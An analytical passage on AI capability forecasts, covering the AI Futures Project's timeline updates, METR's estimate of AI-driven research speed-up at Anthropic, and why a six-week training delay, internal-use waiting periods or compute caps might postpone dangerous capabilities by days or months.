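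Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added new ways to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding. Their preferred method extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives a date of around May 2028. The update also began to simulate training runs explicitly, since a laboratory can't benefit fully from a better algorithm until it has trained a model with it. This change made very fast acceleration less likely, in line with Ord's argument about generation time.

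The forecasters supply the path of computing capacity, so the model has no equivalent of GATE's adjustment cost. They can represent slow construction only by lowering that path.

The November version has much earlier dates. It builds on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and on METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

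The full model's date comes only from simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later. The February 2027 median deserves little weight because it comes from a small and unusual group of simulations in a model that had just missed the most important observation. Several simpler extrapolations in the same update do not depend on that selection, and they gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

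All of these projections depend on evidence from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a less dramatic conclusion from data published by OpenAI and Google. Naam argues that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark implied. Real research work is messier than benchmark tasks, so this is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on time horizons alone. It does not directly contradict METR's estimate, because Anthropic may have progressed faster than OpenAI, and AI that completes shorter tasks can still speed up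 research.

If automation arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project projects, the cost of expanding construction will hardly affect that date. Most of the chips that laboratories can use by then are already installed, on order or waiting for a building. Construction would still affect how long rapid progress could continue afterwards and how many copies of the resulting systems could run.

### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

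Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Most of the progress that leads to a more capable model happens outside the training run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this to offset part of the delay. When the postponed run starts, Anthropic can use six more weeks of algorithmic improvements and any chips that arrived during the pause. The resulting model is therefore better, though later, than the one it would have trained in November.

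What the company loses is the new model's help with research during those six weeks. A rough calculation shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the existing one. Working without it for 42 days then costs

$$42\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1.06}\right)\approx2.4\text{ days}$$

of research. Under this simple account, a loss of two to three days corresponds to a model that speeds up research by about 5% to 8%. If the postponed model would have doubled the pace instead, the loss would be three weeks.

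The median delay can be small even if a few simulations have much longer delays, as long as most reach dangerous capabilities with a model later than the postponed one. If the postponed model would have been the first with those capabilities, the delay could be close to six weeks, minus the time saved by the extra research.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, so research always depends on older AI. The 60-day rule still causes a delay of only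 about four months because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

Limiting the computation available for research has an even larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computation in capabilities research, so the cap cuts that amount by a factor of 4.3. A company whose total computation grows 3.3-fold a year would need about 15 months to regain the original amount under the cap. This makes their estimate plausible if research needs computation for experiments, but it is too long if AI researchers can find the same improvements with far fewer experiments.
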